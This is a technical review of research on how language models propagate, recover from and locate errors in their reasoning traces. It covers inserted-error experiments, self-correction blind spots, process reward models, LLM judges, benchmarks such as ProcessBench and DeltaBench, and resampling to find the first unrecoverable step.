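*Fragile Thoughts* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) compared 13 models, from Ministral 3B to GPT-5.2, on partial solutions to GSM8K problems. It altered the solutions in five ways, using 100 problems for each. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, relative to an unaltered partial solution.

| Alteration | Average of 13 models | Ministral 3B | GPT-5.2 |
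|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong result in a calculation | −18.0 | −58 | −7 |
| Correct value in a different unit | −8.6 | −33 | −8 |
| False equation attributed to the problem's author | −2.8 | −7 | 0 |
| Missing steps | −2.2 | −15 | 0 |
| Irrelevant extra steps | −0.4 | −6 | 0 |

Each test had 100 problems, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. The figures for units are also hard to interpret, because many questions didn't specify a unit, so a model that answered in seconds rather than minutes was not necessarily wrong.

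Wrong calculations lowered accuracy the most, and they were also the errors that larger models resisted best compared with smaller ones. Aravindan and Kejriwal divided each model's accuracy after the alteration by its accuracy before. For wrong calculations, this ratio rose by about 0.19 for every tenfold increase in parameters. It rose by about 0.07 for unit errors and by at most 0.03 for the other three alterations, partly because it was already close to the maximum even in small models. These estimates rely on guesses about the size of the closed models.

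Models sometimes carry a wrong value forward and sometimes correct it. When a partial solution gave 42 + 14 as 54, GPT-4o-mini halved 54 and answered 27 instead of 28. When another gave 40 − 7 as 89, Gemini 3 Flash called it a typo and used 33. An error can also lead to a wrong answer when the model doesn't reuse the wrong value. In a problem about doing five more squats each day, a partial solution ended with a note that the author "thinks 40+5=4". Ministral 8B never used that equation, but it reinterpreted the problem so that the daily increase itself grew, and answered 60 instead of 45.

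Larger models are more resistant to errors, but readers can learn less from their traces about how they reached their answers. Lanham and colleagues found in 2023 that on most tasks, larger and more capable models' answers depended less on their written reasoning.

Recovery can also depend on the size of the error. When Yee and colleagues raised a number in a GSM8K solution by 101 instead of 1, the recovery rate rose from 79% to 98% for GPT-4 and from 32% to 79% for Llama 3 70B. Jia and Mu found almost no effect of size on multistep arithmetic, where the propagation rate was 68.1% after adding 1 to a number and 64.5% after doubling it and adding 3. The two results may be compatible, since the price of a sandwich becomes absurd if 101 is added to it but often stays plausible if it is doubled.

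How much the surrounding text supports the wrong value makes an even larger difference. Yee and colleagues gave GPT-4 three kinds of error in GSM8K solutions:

- After a miscopied number, whose correct value appeared earlier in the text, GPT-4 recovered 95% of the time.
- After a miscalculated number, it recovered 79% of the time.
- After a miscalculated number that appeared a second time, it recovered only 26% of the time.

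So a wrong value becomes much harder to dislodge once it has been repeated, which helps to explain why early errors propagate more.

By contrast, models recovered more often when the text showed signs of carelessness. Replacing ten letters before the error with random characters raised Claude 3 Opus's recovery rate on GSM8K from 70% to 99%. Telling the model to notice and fix mistakes raised it only to 77%. In the dictionary task, however, earlier wrong answers made further mistakes more likely, so not every kind of flaw in the text helps a model recover.

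### Recovery in reasoning models

The models above mostly wrote short solutions. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) interrupted the long traces of nine open-weight reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They used 600 competition mathematics problems that all nine could solve, plus smaller sets of science and logic problems. At five points in each trace they made one of seven changes:

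- two harmless ones: a correct step by another model, or a paraphrase of the trace so far
- two kinds of noise: random characters, or a paragraph from Wikipedia
- three misleading ones: a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, or the opening of a trace about something else

After each change, the model continued the reasoning eight times, and von Recum and colleagues counted it as robust if at least five continuations were correct. Most models were robust on nearly every problem, regardless of the change. The 1.5-billion-parameter model did worst, and early changes did more harm than late ones. The strongest models, EXAONE-Deep-32B and QwQ-32B, stayed above 99% accuracy even after five wrong steps separated by some of their own reasoning.

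Some of the inserted "wrong" steps may have been correct. A language model wrote them, and the one shown in the paper is true. It restates the problem's condition that putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number gives 12 less than nine times the original number. However, the invented fact in the same example is clearly false, and models recovered from invented facts about as well as from the "wrong" steps.

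Models use extra tokens to recover from a wrong step. Eight of the nine wrote traces 9% to 32% longer than the originals. The ninth, Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, wrote traces almost five times as long, but it did the same after a correct step, so the error was not the cause. Irrelevant text added far more tokens than errors did. A Wikipedia paragraph lengthened traces by at least 53% in every model and by 665% in the smallest.

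Normally, about 15% of sentences express doubt, with phrases such as "wait" or "let me check". This share rose straight after most changes and returned to its usual level within about five sentences. After paraphrasing, it fell to about 8%. The paraphrased text was more assertive, and the model continued in the same style. Paraphrasing also lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change, although it kept the meaning, and it shortened the traces of seven of the nine models.

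Von Recum and colleagues conclude that doubt is an important means of recovery. Their evidence is suggestive, but a paraphrase changes more than the amount of doubt. When they tried to add doubt directly by writing "Wait" after a wrong step in the logic problems, robustness rose by less than one percentage point, probably because reasoning models already question wrong steps often enough. Adding "Wait" helped more, by up to 20 points, when the inserted text had started the model on an unrelated topic.

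Robustness depended mainly on which model continued the altered trace. QwQ-32B was robust on 97% of problems when it continued traces from the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The smaller model was robust on 67% when it continued traces from QwQ-32B, barely better than the 65% it achieved on its own traces.

Errors also propagated less often in Jia and Mu's small reasoning model than in the other two models, even though it was less accurate than Gemma on every benchmark. But Jia and Mu altered the numbered solution the model writes after its reasoning, not the reasoning itself, so their result is weaker evidence about errors inside a long trace.

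### Why models leave errors uncorrected

A model may leave an error uncorrected because it can't recognise the error or because it doesn't check. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these causes by placing the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. In one example, the model corrects a user who says that 1 + 1 is 3, but when its own reply begins with 3 as the answer, it ends the reply without correcting it.

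Tsui defines the blind spot as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's reply) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its accuracy when an error is in its own reply instead of the user's message. For example, a model that reaches the correct answer in 60% of cases when the error is in the user's message, but in only 20% when it is in its own reply, has a blind spot of about 67%. The average for 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. The errors ranged from trivial slips to real mistakes in solutions to hard mathematics problems.

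Since these models could often fix the error in someone else's text, lack of knowledge can't be the whole explanation. Tsui points to training data. In five ordinary fine-tuning datasets, the typical example contained no correction markers (words such as "Wait", "But" or "Hold on"). In two datasets of reasoning traces, the typical example had 30 in one and 170 in the other. These counts exaggerate the contrast because reasoning traces are much longer. But fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces reduced its blind spot by 76%, although nearly all of those traces were about subjects other than mathematics. Reasoning models already had little or no blind spot.

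Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89%, without any training. With its thinking mode off, Qwen3-32B recovered from 4.5% of the errors in its own replies. Adding "Wait" raised this to 79%, close to the 89% it achieved with thinking on. This fits with the small effect of "Wait" on reasoning models, which already write such words.

It is less certain that the models overlook errors because the errors are their own. An error in the user's message comes before the model starts its reply, while an error in the model's reply comes partway through, often where the reply could end. Tsui acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the effect of an error's position from the effect of whose error it is. "Wait" may work largely because it stops the model from finishing.

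*SecondChance* (2026) found a similar gap between possible and actual repairs in agents, which are models that carry out tasks by operating software. It identified 57 points in agents' runs where a repair was known to be possible. With a plan to follow, the best of 12 models made 54% of these repairs on two of the benchmarks, and six made fewer than 10%. Without a plan, nine of the 12 made no repairs.

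Reasoning models often keep checking at length after they reach an answer, but most of this checking only confirms that answer. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five mathematics benchmarks. They used another model to find every place where a trace arrived at a possible answer, and called the text between one such place and the next a reflection. Over 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, whether it was right or wrong, and in most cases fewer than 2% changed a wrong answer to a correct one. The text after the first answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

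These figures understate how useful reflection is, because reflection can't improve an answer that is already correct. If the first answer is right 80% of the time, a gain of three points means reflection corrected 15% of the wrong answers. Still, models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, which means they did much of their checking where it was least needed.

Kang and colleagues also fine-tuned two models on traces with different amounts of reflection. Training on traces cut off at the sixth possible answer rather than the first raised accuracy by about four points, but nearly all of the gain came from better first answers. The models did not get much better at correcting a wrong answer.

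This does not necessarily contradict the near-perfect recovery that von Recum and colleagues observed. Kang and colleagues counted only changes after the first complete answer, and a model may repair many steps before that. The two experiments also start from different errors, since the wrong answers in *First Try Matters* were the models' own.

### Inserted errors and a model's own errors

When a researcher inserts an error into a model's reasoning, the model would usually have written something else at that point, and it still has the problem and the earlier correct steps to work from. When the model makes the error itself, the cause, such as a misread condition or missing knowledge, is likely to affect how it checks its work as well.

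*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) tested whether fine-tuning models on traces with inserted errors would teach them to correct themselves. The trained models recognised inserted errors at a high rate, but were much worse at recognising and correcting errors that a model had generated itself, and their overall accuracy hardly improved. The researchers had designed the inserted errors to resemble the models' natural ones and checked that the two sets overlapped closely, so the difference probably lies less in the kind of mistake than in the situations where models make it.

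Tsui also tested natural errors. When a model had made a mistake and left it uncorrected, showing it the same mistake in a user's message led it to the correct answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases. The model could have caught these errors but didn't. The other errors may be beyond its knowledge, or it may have failed to use what it knew in both settings. The 64.5% blind spot therefore shows that models often don't use an ability they have, but it does not measure how many natural errors they could fix by checking.

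Jia and Mu, Yee and colleagues, and von Recum and colleagues all started from problems that the models had already solved. Models make more of their own errors on problems they can't reliably solve, and Jia and Mu's results suggest that errors also propagate more on those problems. For this reason too, a repair rate measured with inserted errors would be too high to use in the formula r/(e + r).

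The inserted errors are also unlike most of the errors GPT-4 makes on its own. Yee and colleagues examined 74 traces in which GPT-4 reasoned incorrectly without any inserted error, and only seven contained a propagated miscalculation like the ones they inserted.

The experiments are still useful. As Jia and Mu point out, models increasingly work with text they didn't write, such as search results, tool output and other models' reasoning, and an inserted error is a fair imitation of a mistake in such text. Comparisons between tasks or models are also more trustworthy than the rates themselves, if they use the same insertion method.

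Studying the errors agents make on their own avoids having to insert errors, but makes it harder to separate cause from effect. *When to Intervene?* (2026) analysed 727 agent runs that contained errors. Agents completed the task in 60.0% of runs where they recovered from every error, 18.0% where they recovered from only some, and 20.6% where they recovered from none. The rate for full recovery may be higher partly because those tasks were easier. But the similar rates for partial recovery and no recovery suggest that one unrepaired error is often enough to make a run fail, even when the agent fixes the others.

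## Finding the first wrong step by reading the trace

Researchers know which step is wrong when they insert an error into a trace themselves, but they have to find the mistakes a model makes on its own. The most direct way is to read the trace and check each step. A *verifier* is a model that does this automatically. It usually identifies the first wrong step, meaning the earliest one that is invalid given the problem and the steps before it, or reports that every step is valid.

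Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) end the *ProcessBench* task at the first error because later steps may follow correctly from a false one, and readers can reasonably disagree about whether those steps are wrong. *LSR-Ben* (2026) uses the same rule for problems in science and logic. A model may still correct the first wrong step, so that step is often not the first unrecoverable one.

### Process reward models

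A process reward model is a language model trained to score each step of a solution. It usually takes the problem and the trace up to the current step as input, and its score estimates the probability that the step is correct. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) predicts that the first wrong step is the first one to score below 0.5. If four steps score 0.97, 0.91, 0.34 and 0.52, the prediction is step 3.

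The approach became popular with *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), in which Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on human judgements of individual steps in solutions to competition mathematics problems. They released about 800,000 of these judgements as the PRM800K dataset.

Human labels are expensive, so many later process reward models are trained on automatic ones. Math-Shepherd, for example, labelled each step by how often rollouts from it reached the correct answer. This doesn't measure whether the step is valid, so a wrong sum would count as a good step if most rollouts recovered from it. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) addresses this by using a language model to check whether the later reasoning had to correct the step. Without this check, rollout labels will become less reliable as models get better at recovering from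 errors.

### Language models as judges

A general-purpose language model can also act as a verifier when prompted to. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, the model receives a problem and a solution split into numbered paragraphs. Its instructions are to review the paragraphs one by one and return the number of the first one with an error, or −1 if there is none.

*Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses a more demanding prompt. For each error, the judge must give the step number, quote the wrong claim, explain why it is wrong and rate its severity. The judge must also drop any criticism that could apply unchanged to a different problem.

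Some newer process reward models write an analysis before they score a step, so the difference between the two kinds of verifier has narrowed.

### Results on short solutions

ProcessBench tests verifiers on 3,400 solutions that 12 open-weight models wrote to mathematics problems ranging from grade-school to olympiad level. Annotators with doctoral-level mathematical training marked the first error in each solution. Zheng and colleagues kept a solution only if three of up to five annotators agreed, which led them to discard about 30%. Even among the flawed solutions they kept from one olympiad-level source, the first three annotators had all agreed on only 48%.

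The benchmark's score combines two accuracies:

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

Here a is the share of flawed solutions for which the verifier correctly identifies the first wrong step, and b is the share of correct solutions that it accepts. A verifier that accepts everything has b = 100% but a = 0, so it scores zero.

Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *GPRM*, published these results in November 2026:

| Verifier | Type | F1 |
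|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | Judge | 87.9 |
| GPRM-14B | Process reward model that writes an analysis | 75.8 |
| GenPRM-7B | Process reward model that writes an analysis | 74.3 |
| GPT-4o | Judge | 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Process reward model trained on human labels | 56.5 |
| Math-Shepherd-7B | Process reward model trained on rollout labels | 31.5 |

Math-Shepherd accepted 71% to 92% of the correct solutions, depending on the source of the problems, but located only 14% to 32% of the errors. Its rollout labels may partly explain the missed errors, although it also started from a different base model than the model trained on PRM800K.

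The best result in the table comes from a 2024 model, so current models would probably score higher. Wang, Singh and colleagues left ProcessBench out of their tests because its easier problems are now too easy for models, and many of its problems may have been in the models' training data. Its solutions are also short, averaging about 260 tokens for grade-school problems and 760 for olympiad ones.

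### Results on long traces

DeltaBench is closer to the traces that reasoning models write. It contains 1,236 long traces from models such as QwQ and DeepSeek-R1, covering mathematics, science, programming and general reasoning. Human annotators labeled each section. In the original paper, *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025), o1-preview had an F1 of 27.0, and the best judge, GPT-4-turbo, had 40.8. Unlike ProcessBench's F1, this one compares all the sections a judge flags with all those the annotators marked.

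By August 2026, scores had risen only a little. Wang, Singh and colleagues measured 43.4 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 47.2 for GPT-5.4. A "jury" of three copies of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which judged each trace separately and then debated their findings, scored 47.9. Part of the improvement over 2025 comes from the new prompt.

They also scored GPT-5.4 on DeltaBench and on Hard2Verify, a set of 200 solutions to recent olympiad-style problems, using the same prompt and the same measure, Balanced F1. Balanced F1 combines the share of wrong steps that the judge flags with the share of correct steps that it leaves alone. A judge that flipped a coin for every step would score about 50. GPT-5.4 scored 83.9 on Hard2Verify, where solutions average about 2,000 tokens, but only 61.8 on DeltaBench. Annotators had marked errors in only 17% of the DeltaBench sections that GPT-5.4 flagged.

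The low figure is partly due to how DeltaBench set up the test. Its scoring counts sections that annotators found useless as well as those they found wrong. It also prompted judges to flag every step that builds on an earlier error, and annotators may not have marked all of those. Even so, a trace full of trials and changes of plan appears to be much harder to check than a finished solution.

Judges also miss errors that a second reading would find. On Hard2Verify, single readings by gpt-oss-120b scored between 67 and 69. Counting every step that any of three readings flagged raised the score to 80.2, close to debate's 82.3. A majority vote scored 67.4, because the three readings seldom flagged exactly the same steps.

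### Where an error begins and where it shows

Most verifiers check each step in order against the problem and the steps they have already accepted. If such a verifier accepts a wrong step, it will judge later steps as if that step were correct. The first step it rejects may then be a later one, where the consequences of the error become obvious.

Take the problem "Find two whole numbers with product 36 and sum 15", and suppose that a model writes:

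1. "36 is even, so both numbers are even. Call them 2a and 2b, where a and b are whole numbers."
2. "Their product is 4ab = 36, so ab = 9."
3. "Their sum is 2a + 2b = 15, so a + b = 7.5."
4. "Two whole numbers cannot add up to 7.5, so there is no solution."

The numbers are 3 and 12. Step 1 is wrong because an even product needs only one even factor, but the assumption looks harmless and no contradiction appears in step 2. It appears in step 3, where two whole numbers add up to 7.5. A verifier that accepted step 1 might reject step 3, although the algebra in that step is correct. If the model were then asked to redo step 3, it would get 7.5 again.

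Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, call the step that introduces an error its origin, and distinguish it from the step where the error is exposed. Their method, PRO, uses prompts to an existing language model and needs no training. It begins by putting two questions to the model about every step:

- *Incoming*: do the problem and the accepted earlier steps support this step?
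- *Outgoing*: is this step a valid basis for the next one?

PRO immediately rejects a step that fails the incoming test. If a step passes the incoming test but fails the outgoing one, the error could be in that step, in the next one, or in a detail that the division into steps hides. PRO splits the two steps into smaller pieces and checks them again. If the inconsistency disappears, PRO clears the step. The earliest step that still fails is the point of exposure. In the example, this would be step 3 if the model detected the contradiction there.

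PRO then works backwards to find where the error began. The language model reads the whole trace and proposes up to five possible steps, and PRO makes sure that the point of exposure is among them. For each candidate, the model rewrites the step using the same earlier text, and PRO repeats the incoming and outgoing tests on the new version. Finally, the model is given the results, the order of the candidates and the full trace, and chooses the origin. In the example, rewriting step 3 changes nothing, while step 1 could become "at least one of the numbers is even", which is true.

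A good repair could fail this test because, as described, the test compares the rewritten step with the original next step, which may itself depend on the error. Here, the corrected step 1 no longer supports step 2, which still uses 2a and 2b. The final prompt can override the test result, but the choice then depends on the model's general judgement of the trace.

### How well PRO finds the origin

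Wang, Yang and colleagues compared PRO with Graph of Verification (GoV), which divides a trace into blocks and checks them from first to last. They used 400 grade-school solutions from ProcessBench and 450 medical traces, half of which contained an inserted error. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of flawed traces in which the method correctly located the error, and the second is the percentage of correct traces it accepted.

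| Model | Grade-school: GoV | Grade-school: PRO | Medical: GoV | Medical: PRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68.1 / 94.8 | 68.1 / 94.3 | 27.6 / 81.8 | 40.0 / 71.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 71.0 / 97.4 | 76.8 / 90.7 | 28.9 / 80.4 | 38.2 / 72.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.7 / 95.3 | 80.7 / 95.3 | 33.8 / 59.1 | 42.2 / 48.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 68.6 / 93.3 | 70.5 / 92.8 | 12.4 / 88.4 | 27.1 / 86.7 |

PRO hardly helps on the grade-school solutions, where its F1 ranges from 0.2 points below GoV's to 1.1 points above. On the medical traces, it locates clearly more errors but also rejects more correct traces, and it still fails to find the first wrong step in more than half of the flawed ones.

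One medical trace concerns a 10-year-old boy with diabetes who needs daily insulin. Step 2 asserts a cause without support, and steps 3 and 4 describe plausible immune mechanisms. The first obvious mistake is in step 5, which mentions "furosemide-producing beta cells", although beta cells produce insulin and furosemide is a drug. GoV identified step 5 as the first error, while PRO correctly identified step 2.

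PRO also improved relative to GoV as depth increased on an adjustable-length arithmetic task. With Llama-3.3-70B, PRO scored 98.4 against GoV's 99.4 at depth 2, but 56.5 against 46.6 at depth 8. This fits the idea that exposure moves further from the origin as a trace gets longer. But the errors in both the arithmetic and medical tests were inserted, and none of the tests measures how often the origin and exposure of a model's own errors are different steps. The small gain on natural errors may mean that the two steps rarely differ, or only that grade-school solutions, at about five steps each, are too short for them to be far apart.

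The researchers removed parts of PRO and tested it on the grade-school solutions with Qwen2.5-32B. Removing the choice among candidates hurt performance most. Without it, PRO located 44.9% of errors, fewer than the 56.3% located by their basic forward check alone. That makes sense because the outgoing test looks only one step ahead and can't connect step 3 of the example with step 1.

Verifiers can also reject a step too early. In a test by Zhang and colleagues, a verifier that saw only the text so far misidentified the first error in 37.6% of cases. Letting it read the later steps reduced this to 15.7%. They attribute most of the improvement to exploratory steps that look like mistakes until later reasoning uses them. Reading the whole trace before judging any step therefore helps with both problems, but it is possible only once the trace is complete.

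### Where first errors fall

Zheng and colleagues found that many first errors in ProcessBench come early, often within the first four steps on the two easier problem sets. But flawed solutions in those sets average only five to seven steps, so the first four make up most of the solution.

In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a much stronger pattern in longer traces. They collected attempts at AMC and AIME competition problems by a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and split them into segments at blank lines. Gemini 3 Pro labelled the segments, with human checks. A segment was marked invalid if it introduced an error that prevented a correct final answer. An *onset* is an invalid segment that comes straight after a valid one.

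Over 85% of error onsets fell in the first 30% of the trace, and 43.5% of the traces had exactly one invalid segment. Traces with wrong answers were much longer than those with right ones, mostly because of the text after the onset. That text continued plausibly from the wrong premise, often for many segments.

The long continuations also make onsets look earlier. An error in segment 20 is halfway through a trace of 40 segments, but only a fifth of the way through a trace of 100. The counts are low partly because the definition of "invalid" leaves out harmless errors. It is also unclear whether an error should count once an earlier one has ruled out a correct answer. The judge may also have missed some errors, since a later version of it, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found only 56.5% of the wrong steps on Hard2Verify.

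The dictionary and swapping tasks repeat the same operation, while a competition problem often depends on an early choice of approach. This difference could explain why these results seem to conflict with those from the dictionary and swapping tasks, in which models made more errors as they went on. The pivotal-step model would predict one or two damaging errors near the start of a competition problem, followed by a long and coherent continuation.

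Zhu and colleagues also measured how uncertain the model was at each token, using the entropy of its probabilities for the next token:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

The entropy H is 1 bit if two tokens are equally likely, and about 0.08 bits if one has a probability of 99% and the other 1%. Average entropy rose sharply where invalid segments began, and was higher in invalid segments than in valid ones. GUARD, a method from the same study for intervening during generation, relies on such spikes. A spike is only a hint of where an error is, because a model can also be uncertain before choosing correctly.

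### How much the first step matters

In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that the first step has an especially large influence on the answer. They start a new step wherever the model writes "Alternatively", so their first step is often a whole first attempt at the problem. In one of their datasets, the first step averages 1,355 tokens.

One study sampled 64 traces for each of 60 AIME questions from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-8B. It cut each trace after the first step, made the model answer immediately, and compared that answer with the full trace's answer. It excluded questions that a model always or never solved, leaving 38 for the DeepSeek model. That model's final accuracy was 40% lower on average when its early answer was wrong, and the correlation between early and final correctness was 0.60. Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern.

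Difficulty explains some of this, because both answers are more likely to be wrong when the question is hard. When Liao and colleagues grouped the questions by difficulty, the gap remained, at 43% for the hardest group and 33% for the easiest. However, questions within a group still differ in difficulty.

They also changed the first step directly. They took the final write-up of a correct solution, removed the sentences that stated the answer, and gave the rest to the model as its first step, followed by "Alternatively". In a second version, they changed the answer by 1 or 10 wherever it still appeared. The DeepSeek model's final accuracy fell from 94.8% with the correct version to 28.5% with the altered one, and Qwen3-8B's fell from 71.4% to 37.0%.

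These drops are far larger than those von Recum and colleagues saw after inserting wrong steps, probably because the altered text was a nearly complete solution in which everything except the final number supported the result. The experiment shows that models often fail to recheck a convincing solution. Liao and colleagues did not test the same text later in a trace, so the experiment can't establish whether the beginning of a trace is special.

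Liao and colleagues' benchmark, LaBoR, gives a better idea of how much a naturally occurring wrong first step lowers accuracy. It pairs 53 competition questions with flawed first steps written by the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. They kept only flawed steps from which neither that model nor the 14-billion-parameter version had recovered. Starting from the flawed step lowered accuracy by 3.7 to 11.4 percentage points, or two to six questions, for seven of eight open-weight reasoning models. The largest model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, was unaffected.

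Even this model solved only 47.2% of the questions, which limits how far accuracy could fall. Still, the drops are small, given that the starting points were chosen because two models had failed to recover from them. Much of the 40% gap in the AIME traces therefore probably comes from how hard the question was for the model, not from damage done by the first step.

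## Finding where recovery is lost by resampling

Resampling measures how much a wrong step lowered the model's chance of a correct answer. The model continues many times from different points in the trace. Reading the trace can show which step is wrong, but not how large this effect is, because that depends on what the model would have written next in other runs. Resampling can also find the point after which the model has almost no chance of recovering.

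### Estimating a continuation value

The share of correct answers among K rollouts only estimates a prefix's continuation value V. The standard error of the estimate is

√(V(1 − V)/K)

For a true value of 0.5, the standard error is 0.18 with 8 rollouts and 0.04 with 128. Small samples can make a promising prefix look hopeless. If the true value is 0.25, all 8 rollouts fail 0.75⁸ ≈ 10% of the time, while all 16 fail about 1% of the time.

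A prefix's value is the average of the values it could have after the next step, weighted by how likely the model is to write each version of that step. If a model is equally likely to choose an approach that succeeds 90% of the time and one that succeeds 30% of the time, the value is 60% before the choice and either 90% or 30% after it. A step therefore lowers the value only if the model might have written something better. If a model misreads a problem the same way in every run, the misreading doesn't lower the value, which was already close to zero. Resampling can't locate an error like that, so someone has to find it by reading the reasoning.

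### How the value changes along a trace

Bachmann and colleagues plotted the continuation value along traces from six models, using 128 rollouts per prefix. In one trace, Qwen2.5-7B works on an optimisation problem about a box. The value rises as the model sets it up, then drops sharply when the model tries a standard inequality that is valid but gives too weak a bound. The value recovers when the model states that two sides must be equal, and again when it solves a cubic equation. The last jump comes from simple arithmetic that this model tends to get wrong, although it reliably does harder arithmetic just before, so a reader could easily misjudge which steps were risky.

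To see how common such patterns are, they divided traces for AIME 2024 questions into 20 chunks. They used only traces that ended in the correct answer, and left out questions that a model always solved. They counted four patterns:

- *Steady*: the value never falls by more than 10 percentage points from one chunk to the next.
- *Sudden gain*: the value rises by at least 40 points from one chunk to the next, not counting the end of the trace.
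- *Tangent*: the value falls by at least 30 points, over any number of chunks.
- *Late guess*: the value is still below 5% just before the end.

| Model | Steady | Sudden gain | Tangent | Late guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45% | 40% | 5% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42% | 62% | 9.5% | 14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15% | 46% | 33% | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 17% | 37% | 40% | 5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (reasoning) | 15% | 55% | 41% | 10% |
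| Qwen3-32B (reasoning) | 36% | 36% | 18% | 0% |

Sudden gains are common in every model, which suggests that a few steps decide much of the outcome, as in the pivotal-step model. Late guesses are correct answers that the reasoning did little to produce. In one trace, Qwen3-0.6B reasons at length without raising its chance of success, then gives the correct answer, 80, and labels it a guess. Such guesses inflate scores on benchmarks that count a question as solved if any of many attempts is right.

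Every trace in the table ended correctly, so the model recovered from these tangents. The AIME figures don't clearly support Bachmann and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning models go on more tangents. Llama-3.1-70B, which is not a reasoning model, had tangents in 40% of traces, while Qwen3-32B had them in only 18%. On MATH-500, an easier set of problems, both Qwen3 models did have more tangents than the other four.

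The shares of steady traces are probably too low. If the true value stayed at 50% throughout a trace, chance alone would produce a fall of more than 10 points between two neighbouring estimates about 6% of the time, and each trace has 19 such pairs.

Many individual traces fall in value and recover, but Bachmann and colleagues prove that the average value over correct traces never falls from one token to the next. In the two-approach example, three quarters of the runs that end correctly took the better approach, so the average value among those runs rises from 60% before the choice to 75% after it.

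### Three types of failure

A wrong answer alone doesn't show whether the model ever had a chance of reaching the right one. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) used continuation values to check this in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, though their main aim was to create labels for testing probes. They sampled 144,000 traces from each of two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on 35,854 hard mathematics problems, and cut the traces into steps of at least 400 tokens. For each wrong trace, they estimated the value at about 60% of the steps, usually with 8 rollouts and sometimes with 16.

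Because the value can fall and then recover, a single low estimate doesn't mean that the model has lost its chance. They therefore define the best reachable value at step t as the highest value at that step or any later one:

V*_t = max V_t′ over all t′ ≥ t

V*_t can never rise as the trace goes on. The first unrecoverable step is the first one at which V*_t is 0.1 or less. Step 0 is the problem before any reasoning. This gives three types of failure:

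| Type of failure | Definition | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never within reach ("capability gap") | V*_t is 0.1 or less from step 0 | 56% | 53% |
| Recovery lost partway | V*_t starts above 0.1 and later falls to 0.1 or less | 39% | 38% |
| Recoverable throughout ("near miss") | V*_t stays above 0.1 to the end | 5% | 9% |

Suppose that a researcher takes 16 rollouts at each of seven points in a wrong trace and gets these results:

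| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rollouts out of 16 | 8 | 10 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Estimated V_t | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| V*_t | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |

The largest drop is at step 2, where the value falls from 0.63 to 0.25. The model can still recover from there, and the value rises again at step 3. Step 4 is the first unrecoverable step because it is the first where V*_t is below 0.1. One of the 16 rollouts from step 4 does succeed, but under the 0.1 threshold a single success doesn't count as a real chance of recovery. The first zero is at step 5.

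Some earlier researchers chose the first step with the lowest estimate, which in this example is step 5. In Subhnil and colleagues' data, that step was also the first unrecoverable step in only 15% of the 4B model's traces where recovery was lost partway, and 13% of the 8B model's.

"Never within reach" is a strong description, because the result depends on the test. The original traces could run to about 16,000 tokens, but each rollout stopped at 4,096, so some problems may look impossible only because the model ran out of tokens. The test could also make problems look more solvable than they were, because it counted a rollout as a success even if it reached the right answer by an invalid argument.

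The first unrecoverable step also may not be the one that did the most damage. In most traces where recovery was lost partway, the best reachable value was already low just before that step. A fall from two successes in 16 to one is enough to cross the threshold. Looking at the large drops as well can therefore help find the most harmful step. Restarting just before the first unrecoverable step may not help much either. In the example, the chance of success is 38% when restarting from step 3, compared with 63% from step 1.

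The labels are also noisy. Of 815 traces labeled as becoming unrecoverable partway through based on one set of rollouts, 76 were labeled as never recoverable and 8 as recoverable throughout based on another set.

### Early errors and late loss of recovery

In traces where recovery was lost partway, the first unrecoverable step came at a median of 70% of the way through the trace for Qwen3-4B and 75% for Qwen3-8B. Yet Zhu and colleagues found that over 85% of errors began in the first 30% of the trace.

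Both findings can hold, because a model can make an error long before it loses the ability to recover from it. Suppose step 2 in the example introduces a false assumption. The value drops, but the model still questions the assumption in some continuations. By step 4, several results depend on the assumption, and the model goes back to check it in almost no continuations. Step 2 is then the first wrong step, and step 4 is the first unrecoverable one. Wang and colleagues also distinguish the origin of an error from the contradiction that exposes it, which could appear at yet another step.

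Experiments with inserted errors fit this explanation. When Jia and Mu altered an early step in Gemma-2-9B's solutions, the model still reached the correct answer about two thirds of the time.

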